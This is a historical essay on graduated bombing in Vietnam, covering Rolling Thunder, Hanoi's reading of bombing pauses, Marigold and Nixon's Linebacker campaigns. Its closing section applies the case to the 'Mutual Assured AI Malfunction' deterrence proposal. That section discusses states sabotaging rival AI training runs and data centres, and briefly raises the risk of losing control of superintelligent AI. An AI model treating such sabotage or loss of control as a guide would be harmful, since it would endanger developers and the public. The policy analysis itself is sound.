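The two sides probably did communicate to some extent, since the ministry had the note long enough to read it and returning it was a clear answer. Even a more willing government would have struggled to meet the American test, which required it to get scattered forces in the South to stop fighting within five days. Hanoi had also been demanding an unconditional end to the bombing, and this pause came with a condition and a threat.

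The second pause was much longer and more public. It began at Christmas 1965 and lasted 37 days, while Johnson sent envoys to capitals around the world to publicize his interest in peace. He also had a message passed to a North Vietnamese diplomat in Burma. Hanoi could not have overlooked the pause and had plenty of time to reply.

In his secret speech the same month, Le Duan urged the party to expose the Americans' "phony and deceitful peace campaign". He had already ruled out talks until the war in the South had gone much further. In January, Dong told American anti-war activists visiting Hanoi that there could be a new international conference only after Washington accepted North Vietnam's four points. Asselin regards these points as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, since they required American forces to withdraw and a coalition including communists to replace the government in Saigon. Later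 that month Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, hinted to a French official that his government's position was perhaps "unreasonable". This was a rare sign of doubt, but it didn't change the policy.

Hanoi thought the bombing pauses were a trick. In September 1965 it publicly argued that whenever the Americans talked about peace negotiations, they took another step in widening the war. This was propaganda, but some evidence supported it. Johnson offered talks in April just as he was sending the marines into combat, and in the two months after the May pause he sharply increased the number of troops. McNamara wanted the winter pause partly to prepare the American public for later escalation, and the raids on the main oil depots followed in June 1966.

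The historian David Kaiser, whom Asselin cites, thinks Hanoi read the administration accurately. In his view, Johnson's advisers used peace statements and bombing halts to suggest that talks might be close, but were not prepared to negotiate until Hanoi signalled that it would meet American terms. Hanoi's leaders were suspicious because of their convictions, but in this case their suspicion was largely justified.

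The pauses gave North Vietnam a practical benefit too. In March 1966, French diplomats in Hanoi passed on the view of Western observers that the North Vietnamese had "largely used the halts to set up new anti-aircraft batteries". Almost any government at war would have taken advantage of such restraint, so the fact that Hanoi did doesn't show that it thought the restraint came from weakness.

The final halt is better evidence that Hanoi read restraint as weakness. When Johnson stopped all bombing of the North on 31 October 1968, days before the presidential election, Hanoi took it as a sign that he was desperate to calm opposition to the war at home. Asselin writes that the halt emboldened Hanoi's leaders because it exposed Johnson's political weakness. But by then Johnson had announced that he would not run again and his party had split over the war, so the halt confirmed a weakness that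 Hanoi could easily have learned about from the news.

### Marigold and the raids of December 1966

The raids near Hanoi in December 1966 were an accidental test of the opposite case, because the Americans escalated the bombing during a diplomatic contact, code-named Marigold. Poland and Italy, with Soviet support, were trying to bring diplomats from the two sides together in Warsaw. The main go-between was Janusz Lewandowski, a Polish diplomat who could travel between Saigon and Hanoi. He summarised the American position in ten points, which Washington accepted as a basis for talks while warning that some were open to different interpretations.

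Bad weather had delayed the raids, so they took place during the final preparations for the meeting. After the last raid, on 14 December, the Poles reported that Hanoi wanted to end the contact.

The North Vietnamese could not have known that the weather had determined the dates. They saw the Americans bomb the edge of their capital for the first time in months while proposing talks, then do it again after a protest. They could naturally have concluded that Washington was trying to force them to negotiate, as Le Duan had told his colleagues to expect a year earlier. In this case the message really was confused, because nobody in Washington had meant to send it, but Hanoi probably didn't find it confusing because it fitted what the leaders already believed.

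Johnson then banned strikes near the centre of Hanoi, which may have made things worse. The order of events could easily have suggested to North Vietnam's leaders that refusing to talk and protesting about civilian deaths had made the Americans back off, though no document shows that they drew this lesson.

If the leaders had been holding out because they thought the Americans would never dare attack Hanoi, raids this close to the city should have made them more willing to talk. Instead, they broke off the contact. This is only weak evidence against the idea that restraint was the main obstacle, because the raids were few and lasted less than two weeks, and Hanoi may have had other reasons to withdraw, such as a misunderstanding about the American terms.

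It is also doubtful that Marigold could have ended the war even without the raids. Merle Pribbenow, a former CIA officer who translated Le Duan's speech, makes this case in the Cold War International History Project's *North Vietnam's "Talk-Fight" Strategy and the 1968 Peace Negotiations*. In December 1965 the party had decided not to negotiate until it won a major victory and broke the Americans' will. Unless the Politburo changed that policy, he argues, Marigold "never had any realistic chance of success". James Hershberg, who has written a long history of Marigold, disagrees and calls it a lost chance for peace.

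Pribbenow's argument is strong about the prospects for a settlement but less so about those for a meeting. The speech was a year old by then, and Le Duan had allowed for talks before victory if they would help limit American attacks. But the conditions he had described for such talks had not been met. By Asselin's account, the military balance in the South had hardly changed since 1965, and China and the Soviet Union were further apart than ever. Le Duan had also kept his conditions from Hanoi's allies, so the Poles and the Soviets may have been trying to arrange talks without knowing what Hanoi would require.

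Hanoi did soften its position soon afterwards. On 28 January 1967, the foreign minister, Nguyen Duy Trinh, said in an interview that a meeting would be possible if the Americans stopped bombing the North permanently and without conditions. He no longer insisted that American troops leave first. Hanoi clearly wanted the raids to stop, and a supporter of the bombing could argue that the December raids had helped bring about the change. French diplomats saw it as a sign of disagreement among Hanoi's leaders. But Hanoi had changed only its conditions for starting talks. That same month, the Central Committee had reaffirmed the aims it had set at the start of the war.

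The raids may therefore have cost the Americans an early meeting in Warsaw. They probably did not cost them a peace agreement.

### What the witnesses said later

Critics of gradualism most like to quote Bui Tin, a former colonel on North Vietnam's general staff. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him in August 1995, and Dornan (1995) added it to the Congressional Record the next day in *Korean War Memorial*, a speech to the House of Representatives. Bui Tin said that if the bombing had been "concentrated at one time, it would have hurt our efforts". But Johnson expanded it slowly, he said, and "it didn't worry us" because North Vietnam had plenty of time to prepare other routes and facilities.

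His point about time is very plausible, since North Vietnam did use the slow pace to build air defences and disperse its oil. But he was explaining why the bombing did less harm than it might have. He did not say that the slow pace had convinced Hanoi that Johnson was weak, or that a faster campaign would have made Hanoi give in. When asked how the Americans could have won, he suggested cutting the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos and, in reply to a further question, training better South Vietnamese generals, but he did not suggest faster bombing.

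He thought Hanoi had doubted American resolve, but for other reasons. The leaders listened to the radio news every morning to follow the American anti-war movement. When Johnson turned down a request for 200,000 more troops in 1967, they concluded that he did not consider Vietnam important enough to call up the reserves. General Nguyen Chi Thanh, who commanded the war in the South until 1967, used to say that "America is wealthy but not resolute".

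The setting of the interview probably affected what Bui Tin said. He had broken with the Vietnamese government and lived in exile in Paris. His interviewer, Stephen Young, was a human-rights activist, and many of the newspaper's readers would have welcomed the idea that politicians and protesters had lost a war the soldiers could have won. Robert Dornan, the congressman who put the interview in the Record, was attacking President Clinton for restoring relations with Vietnam. Bui Tin's account may still be true, but he gave it thirty years later, knowing how the war had ended, when it was easy to remember having been calm.

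His accounts of the Tet offensive suggest how much his story could depend on his audience. In 1995 he said that communist losses had been "staggering" and that Giap had later called Tet a military defeat. He sounded much more satisfied in another interview, apparently given before his exile, which the Boston broadcaster GBH recorded for a television history of the war. There he stressed that Johnson had given up the presidency and the Paris talks had begun, and said that Hanoi had never expected Tet to solve everything at once. He also mentioned the political gains in 1995, so the two versions don't flatly contradict each other, but they leave very different impressions.

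Serving officials had their own reasons to distort their accounts. In GBH's *Interview with Phung The Tai, 1981* (1981), General Phung The Tai recalls that he had prepared the air defences for an "inevitable" American attack before the raid of August 1964. That fits the view that Hanoi expected American aggression whatever it did. But he may have exaggerated his foresight, since he also inflated his gunners' success that day, claiming they shot down eight aircraft when the US Navy admitted losing two.

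McNamara went to Hanoi in 1995 to ask the Vietnamese himself, and met Giap. He returned in June 1997 with other Americans for several days of discussion with retired Vietnamese officials. The Vietnamese generally said that the bombing had made it harder for them to negotiate, because talking under attack would have looked like surrender. One of their generals also said that local commanders had launched the attack on Pleiku in February 1965 without orders from Hanoi. If so, the Americans misread the attack as a signal from Hanoi when they began their own signalling campaign in response.

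These meetings are useful mainly because people from both governments could challenge each other directly. But McNamara had come looking for missed opportunities, and he would have found it easier to live with a war that grew out of misunderstandings than one in which his opponents had understood him and refused. The Vietnamese participants represented a government that still ruled the country and had recently restored relations with Washington, so they had good reason to describe Hanoi as united, reasonable and open to peace. Hanoi does not come across that way in Le Duan's secret speech. Only the claim that the leaders did not want to negotiate under pressure is well supported by the wartime documents.

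Bui Tin described one clear case in which Hanoi read American restraint in the air as weakness, but it came years after Rolling Thunder. In January 1975, after Nixon had resigned, North Vietnam attacked the province of Phuoc Long to test his successor, Gerald Ford. When Ford kept the B-52 bombers on the ground, Hanoi's leaders decided on the offensive that ended the war. Le Duan's letter and speech of 1965 describe nothing similar for the closed areas around Hanoi and Haiphong.

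## Would a fast, full attack have worked?

Admiral Sharp blamed Johnson and his advisers for the failure of Rolling Thunder. "Our air power did not fail us; it was the decision makers," he wrote in a 1977 memoir that *The Air Wars in Vietnam* quotes. Many airmen agreed, and later events seemed to prove them right. In 1972 President Richard Nixon mined Haiphong and sent B-52s over Hanoi, and in January 1973 North Vietnam accepted a peace agreement.

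A fast, heavy campaign in 1965 would probably have done more damage with fewer American aircraft lost, but it is much less likely that it would have made Hanoi give up the war in the South. Nixon's bombing achieved more partly because Hanoi was by then fighting a conventional war that used a lot of fuel and ammunition, and partly because Nixon demanded far less than Johnson had.

### The case for a sharp blow

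Historians usually call the writers who blame gradualness "revisionists" because those writers reject the older view that bombing could never have worked against North Vietnam. Kort largely agrees with them and relies especially on the strategy scholar C. Dale Walton and the historian Mark Moyar. They argue that a fast, full attack in early 1965 could have worked because it would have surprised North Vietnam, which had weak air defences at the time and depended on imports.

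The argument from surprise is partly right, since an early attack would have destroyed more. North Vietnam used the slow pace of the bombing to move its oil out of the big tanks and prepare other routes. But the air chiefs could not have counted on complete surprise, because American aircraft had already bombed the North in August 1964 and twice in February 1965.

Weather was another obstacle to a fast attack. The winter monsoon, which lasts until April, forced commanders to cancel many raids in March 1965. A 28-day campaign starting that month would have lost much of its speed, and waiting until May would have given Hanoi more warning. B-52s could bomb through cloud by radar, but Johnson kept them away from the North in 1965 because he thought the Soviets or Chinese might find a bomber designed for nuclear war too provocative.

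Even if the attack had gone to plan, it would still have had to stop the war in the South or frighten Hanoi into stopping it. The air chiefs were confident that it would do one or the other, largely because of Air Force doctrine. Between the world wars, the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained many of the American air commanders of the Second World War, taught that destroying a few vital industries would disrupt a country's whole society until its people lost the will to resist. According to Clodfelter, the school considered transport, steel, iron ore and electric power the most important targets.

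American officers had developed this theory largely by studying American industry. North Vietnam had only one steel mill, one cement factory and fewer than ten power plants. Johnson bombed them in 1967, and the war went on much as before. Supporters of a fast, full attack can fairly reply that he bombed them one at a time, so the country could adjust to each loss. But North Vietnam's weapons came from abroad, and it is hard to say what part of the war effort would have stopped if Johnson had destroyed all these plants in the same month.

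The argument that North Vietnam's defences were weak at first is stronger. In late 1964 the country had about 1,400 anti-aircraft guns, 34 old MiG fighters and no missile sites. By the end of Rolling Thunder it had nearly six times as many guns, about 200 missile sites and some much more modern fighters. General Momyer thought the Americans could have destroyed the early defences without significant losses. This was probably too optimistic, because gunners shot down two of the 52 aircraft in the raid of August 1964, though one raid is a very small sample. He was right that waiting made the job much harder, and in the 1991 war against Iraq the US Air Force attacked enemy airfields on the first night.

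Destroying the defences would have reduced American losses, but it would not by itself have made Hanoi more willing to comply. Huggins (2000), an Air Force intelligence officer, suggests in his thesis *Airpower and Gradual Escalation* that it might have helped. He argues that if American aircraft had been able to fly freely over the country, North Vietnam's leaders would have felt helpless, and the threat to everything they valued would have been more believable.

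The Americans could have compromised between the two plans of 1965 by quickly destroying the airfields, guns and missile sites but sparing the factories. In the earlier calculation, this would have made the threat more believable (a higher p) without using up much of the damage still threatened (D). But it would also have killed some of the Soviet and Chinese advisers at the bases, and it would not have changed V, the value of fighting on, which was probably the largest obstacle.

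### Closing the ports

Walton argues that a country without industry is easier to cut off because it has to import its weapons. He is answering critics of the bombing, who often say that a farming country has little industry worth hitting. He thinks that mining Haiphong alone would have virtually ended the Soviet Union's freedom to supply North Vietnam, and that attacks on railways, highways and inland waterways would have severely limited what China could send.

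Momyer similarly wanted to hit supplies in bulk, at ports and railway yards, though he did not think bombers could ever cut them to zero. Once the North Vietnamese had divided a shipload among thousands of trucks, boats and bicycles, each target was worth far less than the aircraft sent to attack it.

Walton is right only if closing the ports would have reduced imports below what the war required. The Defense Department's estimate for mining and unrestricted bombing amounts to a 58 per cent drop in import capacity. North Vietnam had so much spare capacity that imports would have fallen only if capacity dropped by more than 67 per cent. The estimate could easily have been wrong by nine percentage points, so Walton may be right that imports would have fallen.

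Even if total imports had fallen sharply, Hanoi would have chosen which goods to do without, and its shipments to the South were so small that it could have kept them up. Most of the ammunition came from China, which could send it overland, whereas the missiles, radars and fighters came from the Soviet Union. Mining Haiphong would probably have harmed the defence of Hanoi more than the Viet Cong, at least while the war in the South remained mostly a guerrilla war.

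The revisionists also have to show that Johnson could have done all this without a war with China. Moyar cites the journalist Edgar Snow's interview with Mao Zedong, published in February 1965, in which Mao indicated that Chinese armies would fight only if the United States attacked China. Walton concludes that "China did not trap US policy makers", who in his view trapped themselves by being too afraid of risk. Evidence of China's caution about the air war gives him some support. But the interview did not bind Mao, and he did not say in it what he would do if American bombers seemed about to bring down the government in Hanoi.

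Douglas Pike, a leading American authority on the Vietnamese communists, supported the air chiefs' view at a symposium in 1983. Comparing Rolling Thunder with Nixon's December bombing, he suggested that if the United States had launched that kind of assault in 1965, the war "might have been over within a matter of months, even weeks", though he acknowledged that conditions had changed vastly between 1965 and Nixon's bombing.

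Pike also thought Hanoi would find it very hard to compromise on unification, which makes a quick surrender in 1965 harder to imagine. His two views are compatible if he meant that heavy bombing would have made Hanoi postpone unification. John Correll, a long-time editor of *Air Force Magazine*, was more cautious. He called Rolling Thunder the best chance of knocking North Vietnam out of the war, but said it was impossible to know what an all-out campaign in 1965 would have achieved.

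### Why speed may have mattered little

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has the best-known alternative explanation. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), he argues that coercion in conventional wars succeeds through denial, which means exploiting the opponent's military weaknesses. He thinks punishment rarely works, even when the bombing is fast.

Pape distinguishes punishment and denial from risk, his term for something close to graduated pressure. Rolling Thunder had elements of all three. It was mainly a risk strategy in the spring of 1965, then mostly interdiction, a form of denial, from that summer. It came closest to punishment in 1967, when the United States attacked power plants and factories. Hanoi did not give in during any of these phases.

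Pape argues that an early, full attack would have worked no better. It would have punished the same small economy, and it could not have denied Hanoi success because the guerrilla war needed so little from the North.

Johnson tried these methods one after another, which gave North Vietnam time to adapt, so the failure of the oil raids in 1966 doesn't prove that the same raids would have failed in March 1965. But cutting off supplies would have hurt the communist war effort in the South less in early 1965 than it would have later. Far fewer North Vietnamese soldiers were there than in 1967, so the communists depended even less on shipments from the North.

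Clodfelter goes further than Pape, arguing in *The Air Wars in Vietnam* that people and food were the only targets whose loss might have hampered this kind of war. He notes that none of Johnson's advisers recommended attacking them. Even if such attacks had forced the North out of the war, he thinks Johnson would probably not have achieved a stable, non-communist South Vietnam. In his view, the Viet Cong did not depend on Hanoi's support or direction, and many of them fought because the Saigon government was corrupt and mistreated people.

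Kort objects that the communists' supply needs were small only up to the early 1960s, before large North Vietnamese units arrived with heavy weapons. He puts the change too early, because those needs were still tiny compared with North Vietnam's imports in 1967. But his objection is right about 1972, when the North sent an army with tanks.

Clodfelter gives good reasons to doubt that bombing could have made Hanoi quit, but he is less convincing when he argues that the Viet Cong were so independent that it wouldn't have mattered if Hanoi had. Hanoi directed and armed them, and according to Kort, men who had infiltrated from the North already formed the base of their armed forces by 1963. If Hanoi had called off the war in 1965, the insurgents would have lost their high command, their reinforcements and much of their ammunition. Some would probably have gone on fighting a government they hated,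 but with much worse prospects.

His other main argument is that Johnson's negative objectives, such as avoiding a wider war, conflicted with his aim of saving South Vietnam. With those priorities, Johnson was never likely to order a fast, full attack. Kort reports that General Wheeler told McNamara on 1 November 1964 that most of the Joint Chiefs would rather withdraw than stay without stronger military action.

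Johnson chose graduated pressure because his aims conflicted, but this does not show that a fast, full attack would have failed under a bolder president. Any president would have had to deal with South Vietnam's weakness. A successful attack could have given South Vietnam time to recover, but its leaders would still have had to use that time to strengthen the state.

Huggins reaches a similar conclusion, even though he thinks airmen have judged gradual bombing too harshly. He finds a compelling case that no military strategy Johnson could have chosen would have brought a lasting peace on American terms, because Hanoi wanted unification too much.

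### What Nixon did in 1972

At the end of March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with more than 100,000 troops, supported by Soviet T-54 tanks and heavy artillery. By then Nixon had withdrawn most American ground forces, so South Vietnamese troops did nearly all the ground fighting. Nixon answered this attack, the Easter Offensive, with a bombing campaign called Linebacker, later Linebacker I.

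Between May and October, American aircraft attacked bridges and supply lines in North Vietnam, mined Haiphong, and bombed the invading army in the South. The South Vietnamese gradually recovered and held on. Meanwhile, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, offered a ceasefire that would leave each army where it stood. Hanoi dropped its demand that President Thieu resign, and by late October the two sides were close to an agreement.

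Nobody had told Thieu about the ceasefire offer. When he found out, he rejected it, and the talks broke down. Nixon expected that in January the new Congress would threaten to cut off money for the war, so he wanted quick results. On 18 December he sent B-52s against Hanoi for the first time, in a campaign called Linebacker II.

For the first three nights of Linebacker II, the bombers flew the same routes at the same times, which let the North Vietnamese gather their missiles where the aircraft turned away from their targets. They shot down eight B-52s and badly damaged five more. After a short pause for Christmas, 120 bombers attacked from nine directions within fifteen minutes, and two were lost. On 28 December Hanoi accepted Nixon's conditions for returning to the talks, and he ended the campaign the next day. According to Clodfelter, North Vietnam had shot down 15 B-52s in eleven days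 but had used up most of its missiles.

| | Rolling Thunder | Linebacker I | Linebacker II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 March 1965 to 31 October 1968 | 10 May to 23 October 1972 | 18 to 29 December 1972 |
| Main effort | Supply routes, later oil, power and industry | Supply routes and bridges, with Haiphong mined | B-52 raids on Hanoi and Haiphong |
| Hanoi's war in the South | Mostly guerrilla fighting | Conventional invasion | Holding captured ground |
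| American aim | An independent, non-communist South Vietnam | Withdrawal, the return of prisoners and time for Saigon | The same, with Hanoi back at the talks and Thieu's consent |
| Result | Talks on ending the bombing | A tentative agreement | A final agreement much like the tentative one |

Nixon's first campaign, in 1972, took more than five months to bring the two sides close to an agreement, even though he mined the main port and faced an army that was unusually exposed to air attack. The air chiefs of 1965 had hoped to finish in 16 to 28 days against an enemy who offered far fewer targets. The timing in 1972 fits the view in Pape's 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil* that even successful coercion usually takes nearly as long as fighting to a finish.

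Linebacker II looks much more like a sharp blow. The Americans dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs in eleven days, or roughly 1,800 tons a day, while Rolling Thunder averaged about 650 tons a day based on Cox's total. Nixon was delighted and told an aide that the North Vietnamese "can't take bombing any longer".

But Nixon was asking Hanoi for very little. North Vietnam had accepted most of the agreement in October, before the B-52 raids, and the version that the negotiators initialled on 23 January 1973 differed little from it. V was therefore small, and a large threat could easily outweigh it. Nixon also meant the raids to convince Thieu that American bombers would return if Hanoi broke the agreement. The raids may well have hurried Hanoi back to the table, but they did not persuade it to withdraw its army from the South, which Johnson's original terms would have required.

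Linebacker II also killed far fewer civilians than Rolling Thunder. North Vietnam's own count was 1,623, compared with the American estimate of about 52,000 for Rolling Thunder. Pape adds that the 1972 campaigns did less economic damage overall. If Hanoi made greater concessions despite suffering less, punishment alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Hanoi may still have feared how quickly the damage was growing, which these totals don't measure.

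### What had changed besides the bombing

The largest military difference was the Easter Offensive. It relied on tanks and heavy guns, which need fuel and shells every day, and trucks had to bring these along roads that aircraft could find. Destroying a bridge in North Vietnam could therefore affect a battle in the South. In 1967, the same loss might have had little effect on a Viet Cong battalion that fought one day in thirty.

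Pape compares combined air and ground forces to a hammer and an anvil. An army that gathers to fight ground troops gives aircraft a good target, but if it scatters to escape the aircraft, the troops can defeat it piece by piece. In 1972 the South Vietnamese army was the anvil. Clodfelter thinks the bombing of the invaders in the South probably mattered at least as much as the raids on the North. The preface to *Gradualism on Trial*, an Air Force history, also stresses that the Linebacker campaigns worked with the mining and the air operations in the South.

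The siege of the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968 supports this explanation, because it happened while Johnson was president. North Vietnamese troops massed around the base for weeks, and B-52s alone dropped almost 60,000 tons of bombs on them. Clodfelter says the bombing and the Marines' artillery destroyed two divisions. American air power could therefore do great harm to a massed army in the same months that it was failing to coerce Hanoi.

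Washington's terms had also become much narrower, above all because the Americans now let North Vietnamese troops stay where they were.

Pape rejects the idea that a change in interests explains the different results, because the value of South Vietnam to each side stayed about the same. But he overlooks the terms of the agreement, which let Hanoi keep an army in the South and try again later. Hanoi therefore did not have to weigh the whole of South Vietnam against the bombing in 1972. Clodfelter's explanation is better on this point, since he counts the narrower American aims among the main reasons for Nixon's success.

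Nixon also had more freedom than Johnson. China and the Soviet Union had become bitter enemies. China wanted diplomatic recognition from him, and the Soviet Union wanted an arms treaty and American wheat. Clodfelter argues that, in return, they left him largely free to deal with North Vietnam.

Nixon mined Haiphong in 1972 without starting a wider war, but that is only limited evidence that Johnson's fears of one were exaggerated. In 1965, China and the Soviet Union were competing to show their loyalty to Hanoi, and Johnson had no bargain comparable to Nixon's to offer them.

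According to Clodfelter's 1987 dissertation, the Americans also had new "smart" bombs that made attacks far more accurate, and the invasion came just before the best flying weather of the year.

Because so much changed at once, comparing the two presidents cannot isolate the effect of heavier bombing. Pape gives most of the credit to Hanoi's switch to conventional war and says the military targets were nearly identical in both periods. Walton would reasonably dispute this, because Johnson never mined Haiphong or sent B-52s over Hanoi. But the events of 1972 also count against Walton's view, since closing the port brought no quick collapse and the final terms favoured Hanoi.

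A Linebacker campaign against a guerrilla war would have been a better test. Nixon said in 1988 that his greatest mistake as president was not bombing this way in 1969, because he thought it would have ended the war that year. But North Vietnam had returned to occasional guerrilla fighting after its losses in the Tet offensive, so the bombers would have had no invading army to cut off. Nixon would have been relying on Hanoi's fear of further damage, as Johnson had.

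Even the success of 1972 was limited. Pape calls it modest and says it halted North Vietnam's operations against the South for several years. That overstates its effect, because fighting continued after the ceasefire and Saigon fell in April 1975. Nixon had promised Thieu that the bombers would return, but he had resigned by then and they did not.

### Does gradual bombing usually fail?

*Bombing to Win* examines 40 strategic air campaigns, from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. For each, Pape asked whether the target accepted the attacker's demands and, if it did, how much air power contributed compared with ground or naval forces. He found that denial accounted for most of the successes and that punishment almost never worked.

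This is useful evidence against the sharp-blow plan, insofar as the plan depended on shocking Hanoi by wrecking its economy. It is less useful for judging gradualness, because Pape sorted the campaigns mainly by what the attacker was trying to do to the enemy and much less by speed. A campaign of either punishment or denial can be fast or slow.

Critics have also found his categories too mechanical, according to War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence. For example, when Johnson bombed a power plant in 1967, he was punishing Hanoi, threatening to do worse, and, if General Wheeler was right, depriving military sites of electricity. A researcher has to decide which of these mattered most before using Rolling Thunder as evidence.

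The War of Attrition between Israel and Egypt shows another way a gradual campaign can go wrong. In March 1969 Egypt began heavy attacks on Israeli positions along the Suez Canal, hoping to force Israel out of the Sinai Peninsula, which it had captured two years earlier. Israel held back its air force at first because using it seemed too provocative. According to Huggins, Israeli aircraft then attacked targets near the canal for nine days in July, paused to see how Egypt and other countries would react, and bombed Egyptian artillery for six days in August. From September to December they attacked positions all along the canal and badly damaged Egypt's air defences.

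At the end of the year the Israeli cabinet decided to bomb deep inside Egypt. Some ministers hoped the raids would bring down President Gamal Abdel Nasser, and most expected the Soviet Union to stay out. Instead, it sent missile crews and fighter pilots to defend Egypt. The war ended in a ceasefire in August 1970, with Egypt better protected than before.

Israel had escalated slowly and watched for reactions, but it still misjudged the most dangerous step. It suffered its serious setback when it escalated sharply and threatened the survival of a Soviet ally, which was close to what Johnson feared in Vietnam. A faster start would not have removed that danger and might have brought it on sooner.

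Huggins cites Bosnia as a case where gradual bombing worked. NATO aircraft began operating there in the early years of the civil war, but their occasional small strikes did not stop Bosnian Serb forces from capturing the protected town of Srebrenica in July 1995. In late August, NATO launched a much heavier campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, within strict political limits. The Serb leaders agreed to a peace settlement that autumn. Huggins considers Deliberate Force a model for future gradual campaigns.

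Pape's explanation of the Bosnian settlement accounts for more of the evidence than the theory that sharp blows work. Supporters of that theory could cite Bosnia just as easily, because the small strikes achieved little and the settlement followed the heavy ones. But while NATO bombed Bosnian Serb command posts, military units and bridges, about 100,000 Croat and Bosnian Muslim troops were attacking a Bosnian Serb army half that size. The Serbs were losing territory, and the bombing made it harder for them to move forces to stop the advance. NATO was also demanding much less than their surrender.

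In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia in steps to force its president, Slobodan Milosevic, to give up control of Kosovo. He gave in after 78 days, which prompted Huggins to ask whether Rolling Thunder had given gradual bombing an undeserved bad name. Pape thinks Milosevic mainly feared an invasion. NATO had put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and widened the roads they would need in Albania. North Vietnam's leaders faced no such threat in 1965, when American officials were assuring them and the Chinese that the United States did not want their territory.

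## What does the case suggest about step-by-step attacks on AI programmes?

Graduated pressure has reappeared in a proposal for stopping any one country from using artificial intelligence (AI) to dominate the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tried to dominate its rivals through AI could expect them to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

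*Superintelligence Strategy* warns about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that had it alone might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper predicts that rivals would attack before either could happen. It identifies the clearest danger sign as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

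Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

- Espionage against AI developers' messages, devices and offices.
- Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or making chips fail more often.
- Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Physical attacks on the same sites.
- Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

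Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Ideally the threat would deter without anyone having to attack. Johnson, by contrast, was trying to stop a war that Hanoi was already fighting, and he did not tell Hanoi which targets he would bomb in response to each refusal.

MAIM looks most like Rolling Thunder when its threat fails to deter a rival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 reply to critics, suggests stepping up interventions if a rival races ahead anyway, to communicate growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. In the worst case, Hendrycks and Khoja write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists a similar argument in MAIM's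 favour, that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits lay and leave time to negotiate.

The 2025 paper is still the usual reference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites it as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. The main writers on MAIM compare it with nuclear deterrence, and none of them seems to have discussed Rolling Thunder, so applying the Vietnam case to AI is an inference.

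### What the critics say

A government can attack a dangerous AI project only if it can recognise one. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips and data centres are easy to watch but may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than American models. The United States might miss the next such breakthrough. It might also attack needlessly after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary national computing service.

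Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is fair, since governments would spy on each other and worry anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to attack at a certain point may feel bound to act on poor information that it could otherwise have ignored.

It is also unclear when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which obviously justified an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that AI already speeds up AI research a little more each year. By the time large numbers of AI systems were doing the research, it might be too late to respond.

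Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to disrupt it. They also think vague threats can deter. Their example is that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example is not very convincing, because rivals may have had little reason to attack the grid in peacetime, whereas AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate a bit more of their research every month.

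Inspections would make the limits easier to define and enforce. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat but has to make the threat before it can get them.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to the last good version. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. The original paper estimates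 that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

The victim might also hit back. Wildeford and Delaney point to a 2018 policy review in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, because the attacker disables the project. But this does not explain why the victim would refrain from retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to see sabotage as self-defence, but a government whose data centre had just been destroyed would probably be the least likely to agree.

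### Time to disperse and shelter

North Vietnam used the early years of Rolling Thunder to move its oil into drums and build air defences. Small attacks on an AI project would also give its owners time to prepare. A company that found intruders in its network could fix the flaw they had used and disconnect its most important computers. It could also copy its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to several secret locations. This would protect the weights even better than the drums protected the oil, because the company could lose a copy and still have the whole model.

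The chips would be much harder to move or hide, so small attacks might make the attacker's covert methods ineffective while leaving the data centres exposed to missiles. An attacker who had planned a long series of cyberattacks could then be left with only physical attacks that still worked. In North Vietnam, too, one kind of raid had created a reason for another.

Hendrycks and Khoja see an advantage in making a rival protect itself with money and effort that would otherwise go into research. Repairing bomb damage put a similar burden on North Vietnam but did not change Hanoi's policy. In a close AI race, though, slowing the rival could be worthwhile even if its policy stayed the same.

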